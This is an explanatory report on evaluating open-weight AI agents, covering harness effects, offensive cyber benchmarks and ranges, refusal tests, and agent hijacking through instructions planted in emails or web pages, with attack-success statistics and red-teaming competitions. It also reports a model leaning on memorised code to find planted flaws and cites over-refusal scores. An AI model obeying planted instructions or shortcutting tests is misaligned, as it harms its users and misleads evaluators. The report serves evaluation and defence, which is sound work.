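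The chat template is a less obvious source of trouble. It is a short script that puts the conversation, tool descriptions and tool results into the exact text format the model was trained on. A wrong marker or a missing line can leave the model unable to call tools properly, even though it still chats normally. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to make Kimi K2's tool calls work as reliably on vLLM, a widely used program for running models, as on Moonshot's own service. It recommends copies of Kimi K2 whose templates Moonshot updated after a certain date. Earlier copies have the same weights, but their older templates make the model work less well as an agent.

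Sampling settings also affect benchmark scores. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that after users complained of strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, the company traced a significant share of the cases to wrong settings. Moonshot's own service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons, and checks that the harness passes earlier reasoning back to the model, but the company cannot impose these requirements on other hosts.

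Many people use open-weight models through such hosts, and Moonshot AI found widespread differences between them and its own service. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same requests, 4,000 of them according to SourcePulse, and counts how often the model responds with a tool call. In the results for 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service and 1,984 on its faster one. On the host Fireworks it made 1,703, 13 per cent fewer than on the standard service, though those calls were in the correct format.

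Some variation is normal at a temperature of 1.0. Moonshot's own services differed by 26 calls, but the shortfall at Fireworks is about ten times as large. An agent that answers in text when it should have called a tool may stop before the task is done. However, the count does not distinguish useful calls from others, and Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to the model. An evaluator would want to see a difference in completed tasks before concluding that Fireworks ran the model badly.

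The choice of prompt can affect a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. CAISI ran its mathematics tests using a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. On OTIS-AIME, the four models in the table are within 3 points of one another. The prompt may have raised scores by leading the model to reason more carefully, or merely by getting it to put the answer where the grading program could find it.

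The harness probably has the largest effect on an agent's score. Peng and colleagues tested Orchard's personal assistant agent, Orchard-Claw, on the Claw-Eval benchmark. Its pass@3 was 59.6 per cent, and rose to 73.9 per cent without further training when they paired it with a stronger harness, ZeroClaw. The developers of SERA, a coding model, had trained and tested it in a different harness from the one Raoof and colleagues used. Raoof and colleagues therefore ran it in both and averaged its better result on each benchmark, which is fairer to the model than using only an unfamiliar harness.

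CAISI uses the same harness for every model, which removes an obvious source of unfairness but still leaves an advantage for any model whose training happened to resemble that harness. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to its prompt, harness and token budget. The scores are best read as what a competent user would get from a plain setup, and they aren't enough to predict performance in a particular deployment or to estimate the danger of a release. A company that wants to deploy GLM-5.2 should test it in the harness and at the precision it will use. Estimating the danger of a release requires finding the best result a determined outsider could get, which takes several harnesses and more effort.

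### What a report must state

Without these details, a second evaluator who gets a different score cannot tell whether the first one made a mistake. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only from transcripts that other evaluators had posted. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers 101,843 results for 5,816 models, finds systematic gaps in what developers and evaluators report.

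Official guidance on evaluating agents is still being developed. CAISI circulated *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* with a draft standard in early 2026, and Princeton University researchers responded with findings on how reliably agents perform. In July, the international network NAAIMES (2026) issued a best-practice document that excludes agents because they raise additional questions about reliability, harness design and the sandbox.

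The table lists what a reader would need in order to repeat a test of an open-weight agent, and what CAISI disclosed for GLM-5.2.

| Detail | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | Source named, but no version identifier |
| Precision | 8-bit |
| Hardware and serving software | Chips named, software not named |
| Chat template | Not stated |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Developer's recommended settings, maximum reasoning |
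| Prompts | Mathematics prompt printed in full |
| Harness | Inspect's ReAct agent |
| Budget | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens, depending on the benchmark |
| Attempts per task | Not stated |
| Internet access | Not stated |
| Benchmark version and number of tasks | Given for most public benchmarks, not for PortBench |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors |
| Safeguards | Refusal training left in place; hosts' filters switched off for the American models |

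CAISI discloses more than most developers do, and an outsider could come close to reproducing its SWE-bench result. Most of the details it omits matter a good deal for downloaded weights but little for a hosted model, where the developer controls the template and the serving software.

Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench result, because the tasks are kept private to stop developers from training on them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that an evaluator could publish transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks and keep the rest secret. Readers could then check that the agent had working tools, did not run out of budget on trivial steps and did the work that its score implies.

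## Testing autonomous cyber operations

Developers train coding agents to read unfamiliar programs, run them and keep trying until something works. An attacker needs much the same skills to break into a computer system. In 2026, offensive cyber work became the main dangerous capability that evaluators tested in open-weight agents.

Two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted much of the concern. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make the software do something its owner does not allow. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, but UK AISI also counts both models among the largest jumps it has seen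 since it began tracking cyber capabilities in 2023.

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Their head start lasts until an equally capable open-weight model appears, because its developer cannot choose who uses it. UK AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so at least part of the model's cyber capability was intended. The company nonetheless calls the capability "emergent", which suggests a by-product of general training.

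Cyber skill is easier to test than most other dangerous capabilities. An evaluator can build a vulnerable system, isolate it from the internet and have a program check whether the model's attack worked. Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon would require people, a laboratory and a safe substitute for the weapon.

### Short tasks, exploits and simulated networks

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI first tested models through chat, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and later with simulated attacks on whole networks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must get past the defences of a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. These challenges measure separate skills, such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models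 first succeeded at expert-level tasks in 2025. Two years earlier, they could complete only apprentice-level ones.

CAISI uses 285 difficult challenges of this kind, which it calls CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2 completed 39.3 per cent, compared with 48.4 for Opus 4.8, 65.6 for Mythos Preview and 70.5 for GPT-5.5.

Exploit-development benchmarks test one difficult skill in more depth. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It does not have to find the flaw, because it receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. The score counts the milestones the agent reaches, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

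Models now differ much more in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. The eight models on Z.ai's Hugging Face page all score between 77 and 85 per cent on CyberGym, which covers the discovery of known vulnerabilities, but their ExploitBench scores range from 24 to 78. GLM-5.3 leads Anthropic's Fable 5 by 0.7 points on CyberGym, which is less than the standard error of a single run (about 0.9 points on 1,507 tasks). Epoch AI similarly argues that the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid Mythos Preview's advantage in developing exploits.

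The third type of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to attack in stages. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and must find its own route through it, so it needs to plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over a very long trajectory.

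### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In July 2026, UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran models on The Last Ones, generally ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest closed model on short tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
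| Result on The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full range run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On the range, however, V4-Pro trails the frontier by more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 got further despite being seven months older and not among the leading closed models for cyber work. V4-Pro's result on the short tasks can also be interpreted differently. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

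The evidence that the gap has narrowed is therefore stronger for GLM-5.2 than for open-weight models in general. The earlier figure also comes from internal tests, and UK AISI's comparison does not include their detailed results. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but the expert level has only eight tasks.

UK AISI cautions that the result does not predict when open models will make the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched models from before that jump. An open model could match a February model four months later and still be far less capable than an April one.

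Cost matters because an attacker can retry. A cyber range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which would pay for about 71 runs with V4-Pro. But repeating a cheap run helps only if the model has some chance of getting past the step where it stalls. The saving is clearer on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solve, where V4-Pro costs about a forty-fifth as much. UK AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other providers. Someone running the weights privately would pay for machines instead.

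### Kimi K3's result on the network range

UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights. Instead, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint cyber assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them. People could therefore read an independent assessment before deciding whether to download K3. The evaluators ran only some tests because of how the model was hosted, and they updated the assessment on 12 August.

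K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. One of the US models completed the range in six of ten attempts, and another did so in seven.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that completes the range 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests. If K3's true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who could retry freely would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven runs. I think the single completion is more informative about the danger of a release than the average of 17 steps, because an attacker needs only one successful run.

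On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. With only 41 tasks, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. All the tasks also concern V8, a heavily studied and well-protected program, so K3 might do better against software that receives less attention.

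These results may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had far more post-training.

### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). The difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the attempts are independent, so the test does not show that either model is better. The uncertainty is probably larger, because 410 is ten times the number of tasks and repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together.

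Anthropic also chose 100 tasks at random from its private Binary Exploitation benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program's execution in 4 per cent of them and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Four successes are few, but a model with a true success rate of 4 per cent would fail all 100 tasks less than 2 per cent of the time, so GLM-5.3 seems to have a skill that GLM-5.2 largely lacked. Because the two models share a base, that skill must come from post-training.

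In other tests, researchers worked with the models. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working browser exploit. This took eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of human attention. The low cost would interest an attacker, but the human attention came from security researchers. A novice might not have known what to tell the model or when to correct it, so the result is better evidence of how much the model helps experts than of what it can do on its own.

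Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, Tom's Hardware notes, plans to list on the stock market. But Anthropic's main finding has independent support. On 17 September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

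GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview, a model from April, but Z.ai's own results put it well behind newer closed models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-development tasks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 130, Fable 5 247 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 293. The journalists Baptista and Chen say Fable 5's scores came from Mythos 5, a version of that model without its cyber safeguards.

ExploitGym's time limits also favour fast models. Z.ai adjusted for each model's usual output speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and K3 completed 36. At those speeds, K3 needs about six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 can in two, and with six hours it completed 70. So when both models can write about the same amount, GLM-5.3 completes one and a half times as many tasks as K3, rather than nearly three times as many.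 The speeds will be different on other hardware.

In October, the security company Irregular published results on attacks with many dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The model moved between machines in simulated networks and repaired its own tools when they failed. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, but the tests differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

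Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had recalled parts of the code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and spot the change, even without internet access.

The 80 per cent figure includes some runs in which the model had already found the flaw and used the remembered code only to confirm it. Still, a model looking for an unknown flaw in real software has no clean version to recall, so the test probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 would do there. Memory is less of a concern on ExploitBench, because the patch already shows the agent where the flaw is. A model could still gain by remembering a published exploit, but Anthropic quotes a co-author of the benchmark as saying that, in at least one case, Mythos Preview used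 a technique in an exploit about which no public information existed.

### Why ExploitBench scores do not line up

Four sets of ExploitBench results cover overlapping models, and they look as though they belong on one scale. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | What the figure counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July | Milestones reached | 21.4 | – | – | 57.2 |
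| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Milestones reached | 24 | – | 32 | – |
| Z.ai, August | Milestones reached, combined over three revisions | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | – |
| Anthropic, September | Attempts that produced a complete exploit | – | 12.2 | – | 13.7 |

Mythos Preview's two scores show how much the choice of measure matters. An agent that reaches half the milestones on every task but never finishes an exploit would score 50 per cent by CAISI's method and zero by Anthropic's. K3's 32 per cent consists entirely of such partial progress. Complete exploits are the better measure for a defender who wants to know whether a model can take over a browser. Milestones are more useful for tracking progress, because they distinguish a model that has nearly completed an exploit from one that has barely started.

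The joint assessment counts 41 samples per model, so its figure of 20 complete exploits out of 41 for the leading models is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 56 out of 410 for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each task, GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits could come from as few as five tasks or be spread across all 41.

Z.ai runs each task in three revisions and credits the model with every milestone reached in any of them, which can raise the score without any change in the model. If one run reaches two milestones and another reaches a different two, their combined result is four, while their average is two. CAISI reports the share of milestones reached and does not describe combining runs. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in UK AISI's Inspect software, whereas Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Both allowed 300 rounds per task.

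Even Z.ai's own row may combine scores from different methods. Its notes describe how it ran GLM-5.3 but not the other models, and its score for K3 is exactly the 32.2 per cent that ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives for the joint assessment. Z.ai may have taken the older scores from elsewhere. If so, some of GLM-5.3's 30-point lead over GLM-5.2 could come from a difference in harness, though Anthropic's private test suggests that much of the improvement is real.

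GLM-5.2's scores of 21.4 and 24 per cent are harder to explain, because CAISI took part in both assessments and published them about two weeks apart. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second is similarly precise, the difference is about twice what chance would typically produce. A change in the harness or scoring could account for it, but the joint assessment does not give enough detail to tell. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, but it shows that a two- or three-point difference between reports means little.

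### From a simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones range has no defenders, no security software that responds to attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also ensured that it can be completed. An agent that tries every possible route might be caught at the third step in a monitored company network but can continue to the seventeenth on the range. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Evaluators could learn more by adding monitoring to the range and recording how many alerts each agent triggers before each milestone.

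For the capability comparisons with US models, CAISI and the joint evaluation team switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. The open models had no such safeguards, and the refusals trained into their weights barely interfered. This setup is right for comparing ability, but ordinary customers of closed models have to get past the safeguards. For an attacker who cannot, an open model may be the most capable tool available, even if it trails by 30 points on a benchmark.

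UK AISI probably underestimated the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It thinks the underestimate is slight, but the gap could be larger on long tasks, where results depend heavily on the harness.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stopped making progress. It may have lacked the cyber skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan after millions of tokens. UK AISI says it is not possible to tell which from the trajectories alone. Evaluators could test this by giving the model the next step as a separate short task. If it failed, the problem would be cyber skill, but if it succeeded, the likelier cause would be planning or memory. An outsider might improve those with a better harness, which anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could use with their existing copy.

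## Testing whether the agent refuses harmful tasks and resists hijacking

In the cyber tests, refusals rarely stopped the open models from attempting an attack. That made their capability easier to measure, but it also suggests that they would help an attacker who asked. An agent should refuse when its user asks it to do harm. It can also do harm because an outsider has planted instructions in an email or web page that it reads, which is called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. The agent should then ignore the planted text and carry on with its user's task. A model may be good at refusing and bad at resisting hijacking, so evaluators test the two separately.

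### Openly malicious requests

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyber attacks. Each was a single message with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage. CAISI included the purpose because many cyber tasks can also be legitimate work. Language models graded the replies and counted those that complied fully. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests.

CAISI repeated the test with 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and reported the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's replies, so someone relying on published jailbreaks would often gain nothing.

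The results were worse in biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test measures how readily the model answers, not how much its answers would help someone.

### Exploit development over many steps

CAISI ran its agentic test on ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages, up to 300, each agent completed before the model refused or a safeguard blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. This result makes frequent refusals unlikely, but ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional ones. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten.

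The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Other open models behave much like GLM-5.2. UK AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's network range once, despite any refusal training it may have had.

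GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's sensitive questions, which may seem to conflict with SaferAI's biology result. The results most likely differ because SaferAI's dual-use tasks looked more like ordinary scientific work.

CAISI similarly concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber attacks when a request has no openly malicious framing. Training could easily cause this, because a model taught to refuse using examples of harmful requests in conversation may learn to react to their wording. In an exploit task, the agent receives a program and a patch, compiles code, runs it and studies the crash. Each step also occurs in ordinary debugging, so the model may never reach one that resembles the requests it learned to refuse. Training on completed trajectories, with rewards for finishing, also gives the model more practice at continuing.

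CAISI's two cyber tests differ in both wording and length, so they can't show which difference affects whether GLM-5.2 refuses. An evaluator could test this by adding a malicious purpose to the exploit tasks. If GLM-5.2 then refused them, its refusals would depend mainly on wording. If it continued anyway, its refusal training probably does not carry over to work with tools.

CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including classifiers outside the weights, but ran GLM-5.2 with no added safeguards, as a self-hosting user might. This is a fair comparison of what users can obtain, but it does not show that the American models would refuse harmful requests without their added safeguards. Z.ai's own hosted service might also block requests that GLM-5.2 alone does not refuse.

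### When defenders need the same help

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety when defenders ask for the same work as attackers. Security staff, for example, build exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. A simple refusal test would have scored a commercial model well for refusing to help Hugging Face defend itself in July 2026.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers the defensive benefit overstated. He argues that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. If he is right, the harm from helping attackers may outweigh the benefit to defenders. But a refusal rate doesn't measure whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability.

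One improvement is to test harmful and harmless requests together, because results from only one kind can be misleading. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues) contains 1,010 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart and four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. Among the older models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14 out of 100 but an over-refusal score of 22, meaning that it often refused harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78 and an over-refusal score of only 0.06.

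This works when the harmful and harmless requests differ in their text. In exploit development, the requests may be identical and differ only in whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. Evaluators could put evidence about this in the environment, such as the owner's written permission in one copy of a task and signs that the user had stolen the account in another. A model that refused only the second copy would be using the evidence, while one that refused both would just be reluctant to do cyber work.

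A user could still deceive a model that passed this test by forging a permission letter. A company that hosts a model can check a customer's identity, but nobody checks who is running an open-weight model at home. I would therefore count refusals of openly malicious requests, which few legitimate users make, more heavily than refusals of exploit development.

### How evaluators test hijacking

Suppose the owner of the booking shop asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The harness puts the owner's request and the email into the same input, and the model has to work out which instructions to follow. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes agent hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

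Each scenario in a hijacking test combines a legitimate user task with a malicious task hidden in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. An agent that can't use its tools would never complete it, so a low attack success rate is reassuring only if the agent can also finish the user's task.

The way an attack is delivered matters a good deal in hijacking tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's own tests found that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, while attacks hidden in content the agent processed succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. The tests used different attacks, so delivery alone does not explain the gap, but a good result in chat is clearly not enough to show that an agent is safe.

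Weak attacks can also make an agent look much more secure than it is, as happened in CAISI's early work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services from ETH Zurich, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against the model on some of the user tasks and tried them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments.

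### GLM-5.2 under public and adapted attacks

CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, includes public attacks and attacks adapted to each model. The agent works in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hides attacks in each of the three and uses four malicious tasks, making 12 combinations.

For each combination and each model, CAISI tries 31 public attacks on a development set, picks the most successful and measures its success rate on a separate test set. Picking and measuring the attack on the same data would exaggerate its success rate. Suppose all 31 attacks had a true success rate of 5 per cent and CAISI tried each in 20 scenarios. There would be about a 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeded three or more times, an apparent rate of 15 per cent or higher. That attack's expected rate on new scenarios would still be 5 per cent.

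None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 on the test set. But they were public before CAISI's test, so Z.ai could have trained the model to resist them or similar attacks.

CAISI generates its adapted attacks with an automated system that searches for weaknesses in a particular model. The system tests one candidate attack at a time and records the success rate of the best one so far. CAISI ran the search five times per model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

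This is better evidence of general resistance than the result with public attacks, but it covers only one malicious task hidden in one place. CAISI therefore says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The closed models also had their developers' outer safeguards switched on, which may explain some of their lead. If so, an operator could narrow the gap by adding similar safeguards to GLM-5.2.

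People can find attacks that an automated search misses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants had to hijack the agent and conceal this from the user. This test is demanding but realistic, because a user who notices a hijacking may be able to stop it. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

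CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and did not consistently fall as capability rose.

### How risk grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. The pass@3 calculation extends to any number of attempts, k. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance P of at least one success is:

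P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after 50.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes test results for 78 models. Its 17 benchmarks cover risks from biological misuse to reward hacking, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. For hijacking, the tracker gives the chance that an agent is compromised within 15 attacks. Most of the results below are from iAfrica, and the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro is from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The last column comes from solving the formula for p. All figures are percentages.

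| Model | Weights | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3 | 17 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3 | 0.16 |

Nemotron's rate is about 110 times Argon's per attack but 41 times Argon's over 15 attacks. The ratio is smaller over 15 attacks because Nemotron's rate is by then close to 100 per cent and can rise little further. If the formula held, an attacker would still have an even chance of compromising Argon after about 450 attacks.

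Results should also be compared over the same number of attempts. Gray Swan reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse fail 2.9 per cent of the time in a single attempt. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would give a 36 per cent chance of at least one failure, so the single-attempt figure is not directly comparable with Argon's hijacking rate of 2.3 per cent.

In practice, attempts are not independent, as CAISI's experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded on average 57 per cent of the time in one attempt and 80 per cent after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. An 80 per cent success rate after 25 independent attempts would imply only a 6 per cent chance per attempt.

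The tasks evidently differed in difficulty. If attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time on four of them and never on the fifth, the average success rate would be 57 per cent after one attempt and only 80 per cent after 25, because repeating the attack would not help on the fifth task.

Differences between attacks have the opposite effect. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan used 15 different attacks. If one always worked and the other 14 never did, the average success rate would be 6.7 per cent. The formula would predict a 64 per cent chance of compromise within 15 attacks, but the true chance would be 100 per cent.

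Attackers also differ in skill and learn from failure. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest had 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would almost certainly succeed. Participants averaged over 1,200 attempts, yet about three quarters never succeeded. Some may have tried only a few times, but differences in skill probably explain much of this result.

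The per-attack rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing results on a common scale, but not for predicting what will happen to a particular agent. Argon's 2.3 per cent could mean a small risk in every scenario or a serious weakness in a few, and an operator would need results for each type of task to know which. CAISI also recommends reporting tasks separately because their consequences differ. Sending a harmless email to a stranger, for example, is much less serious than sending out a user's files.

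Gray Swan has commercial ties to several companies whose models it tests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Gray Swan's clients, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst on hijacking, so there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured it. Gray Swan's clients may also have trained their models against attacks from its contests. This would make those models more secure against similar attacks, but the tracker could then overstate their lead against unfamiliar ones.

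### Running an agent on open weights

A company that runs an open-weight agent itself has to supply the outer defences that a closed model's developer would provide. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and further attack testing among these duties. Such defences can matter even for a leading closed model. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31 per cent of the time before its safeguards engaged.

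Operators can buy or download some of this protection. Gray Swan sells a filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs and can block its access to tools. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The harness can also limit the damage from an attack that gets through. For example, the shop's owner could let the email agent read messages but not send them, or could approve each message before it goes out. Evaluating the weights alone doesn't test any of these measures, so the operator has to repeat the hijacking tests on the complete system.

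An outsider who knows which open-weight model a company uses can also practise on an identical copy, where nobody else sees the failed attempts. Attempts on a hosted model have to go through the developer's servers, where monitoring may reveal a pattern and lead to a ban. With a private copy, the attacker might make thousands of attempts and send the company only the one that worked. In the formula, k is then the number of attempts the attacker has enough computing time to make, and a limit on incoming messages does little to reduce it.

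The company's filters, standing instructions and tools may differ from those around the copy, so an attack that works on the copy could fail against the real target, although CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did carry over to new environments. An attacker may not need a copy of the same model either. In the 2026 competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Operators of a weakly protected open model therefore also have to worry about attacks developed against closed models.

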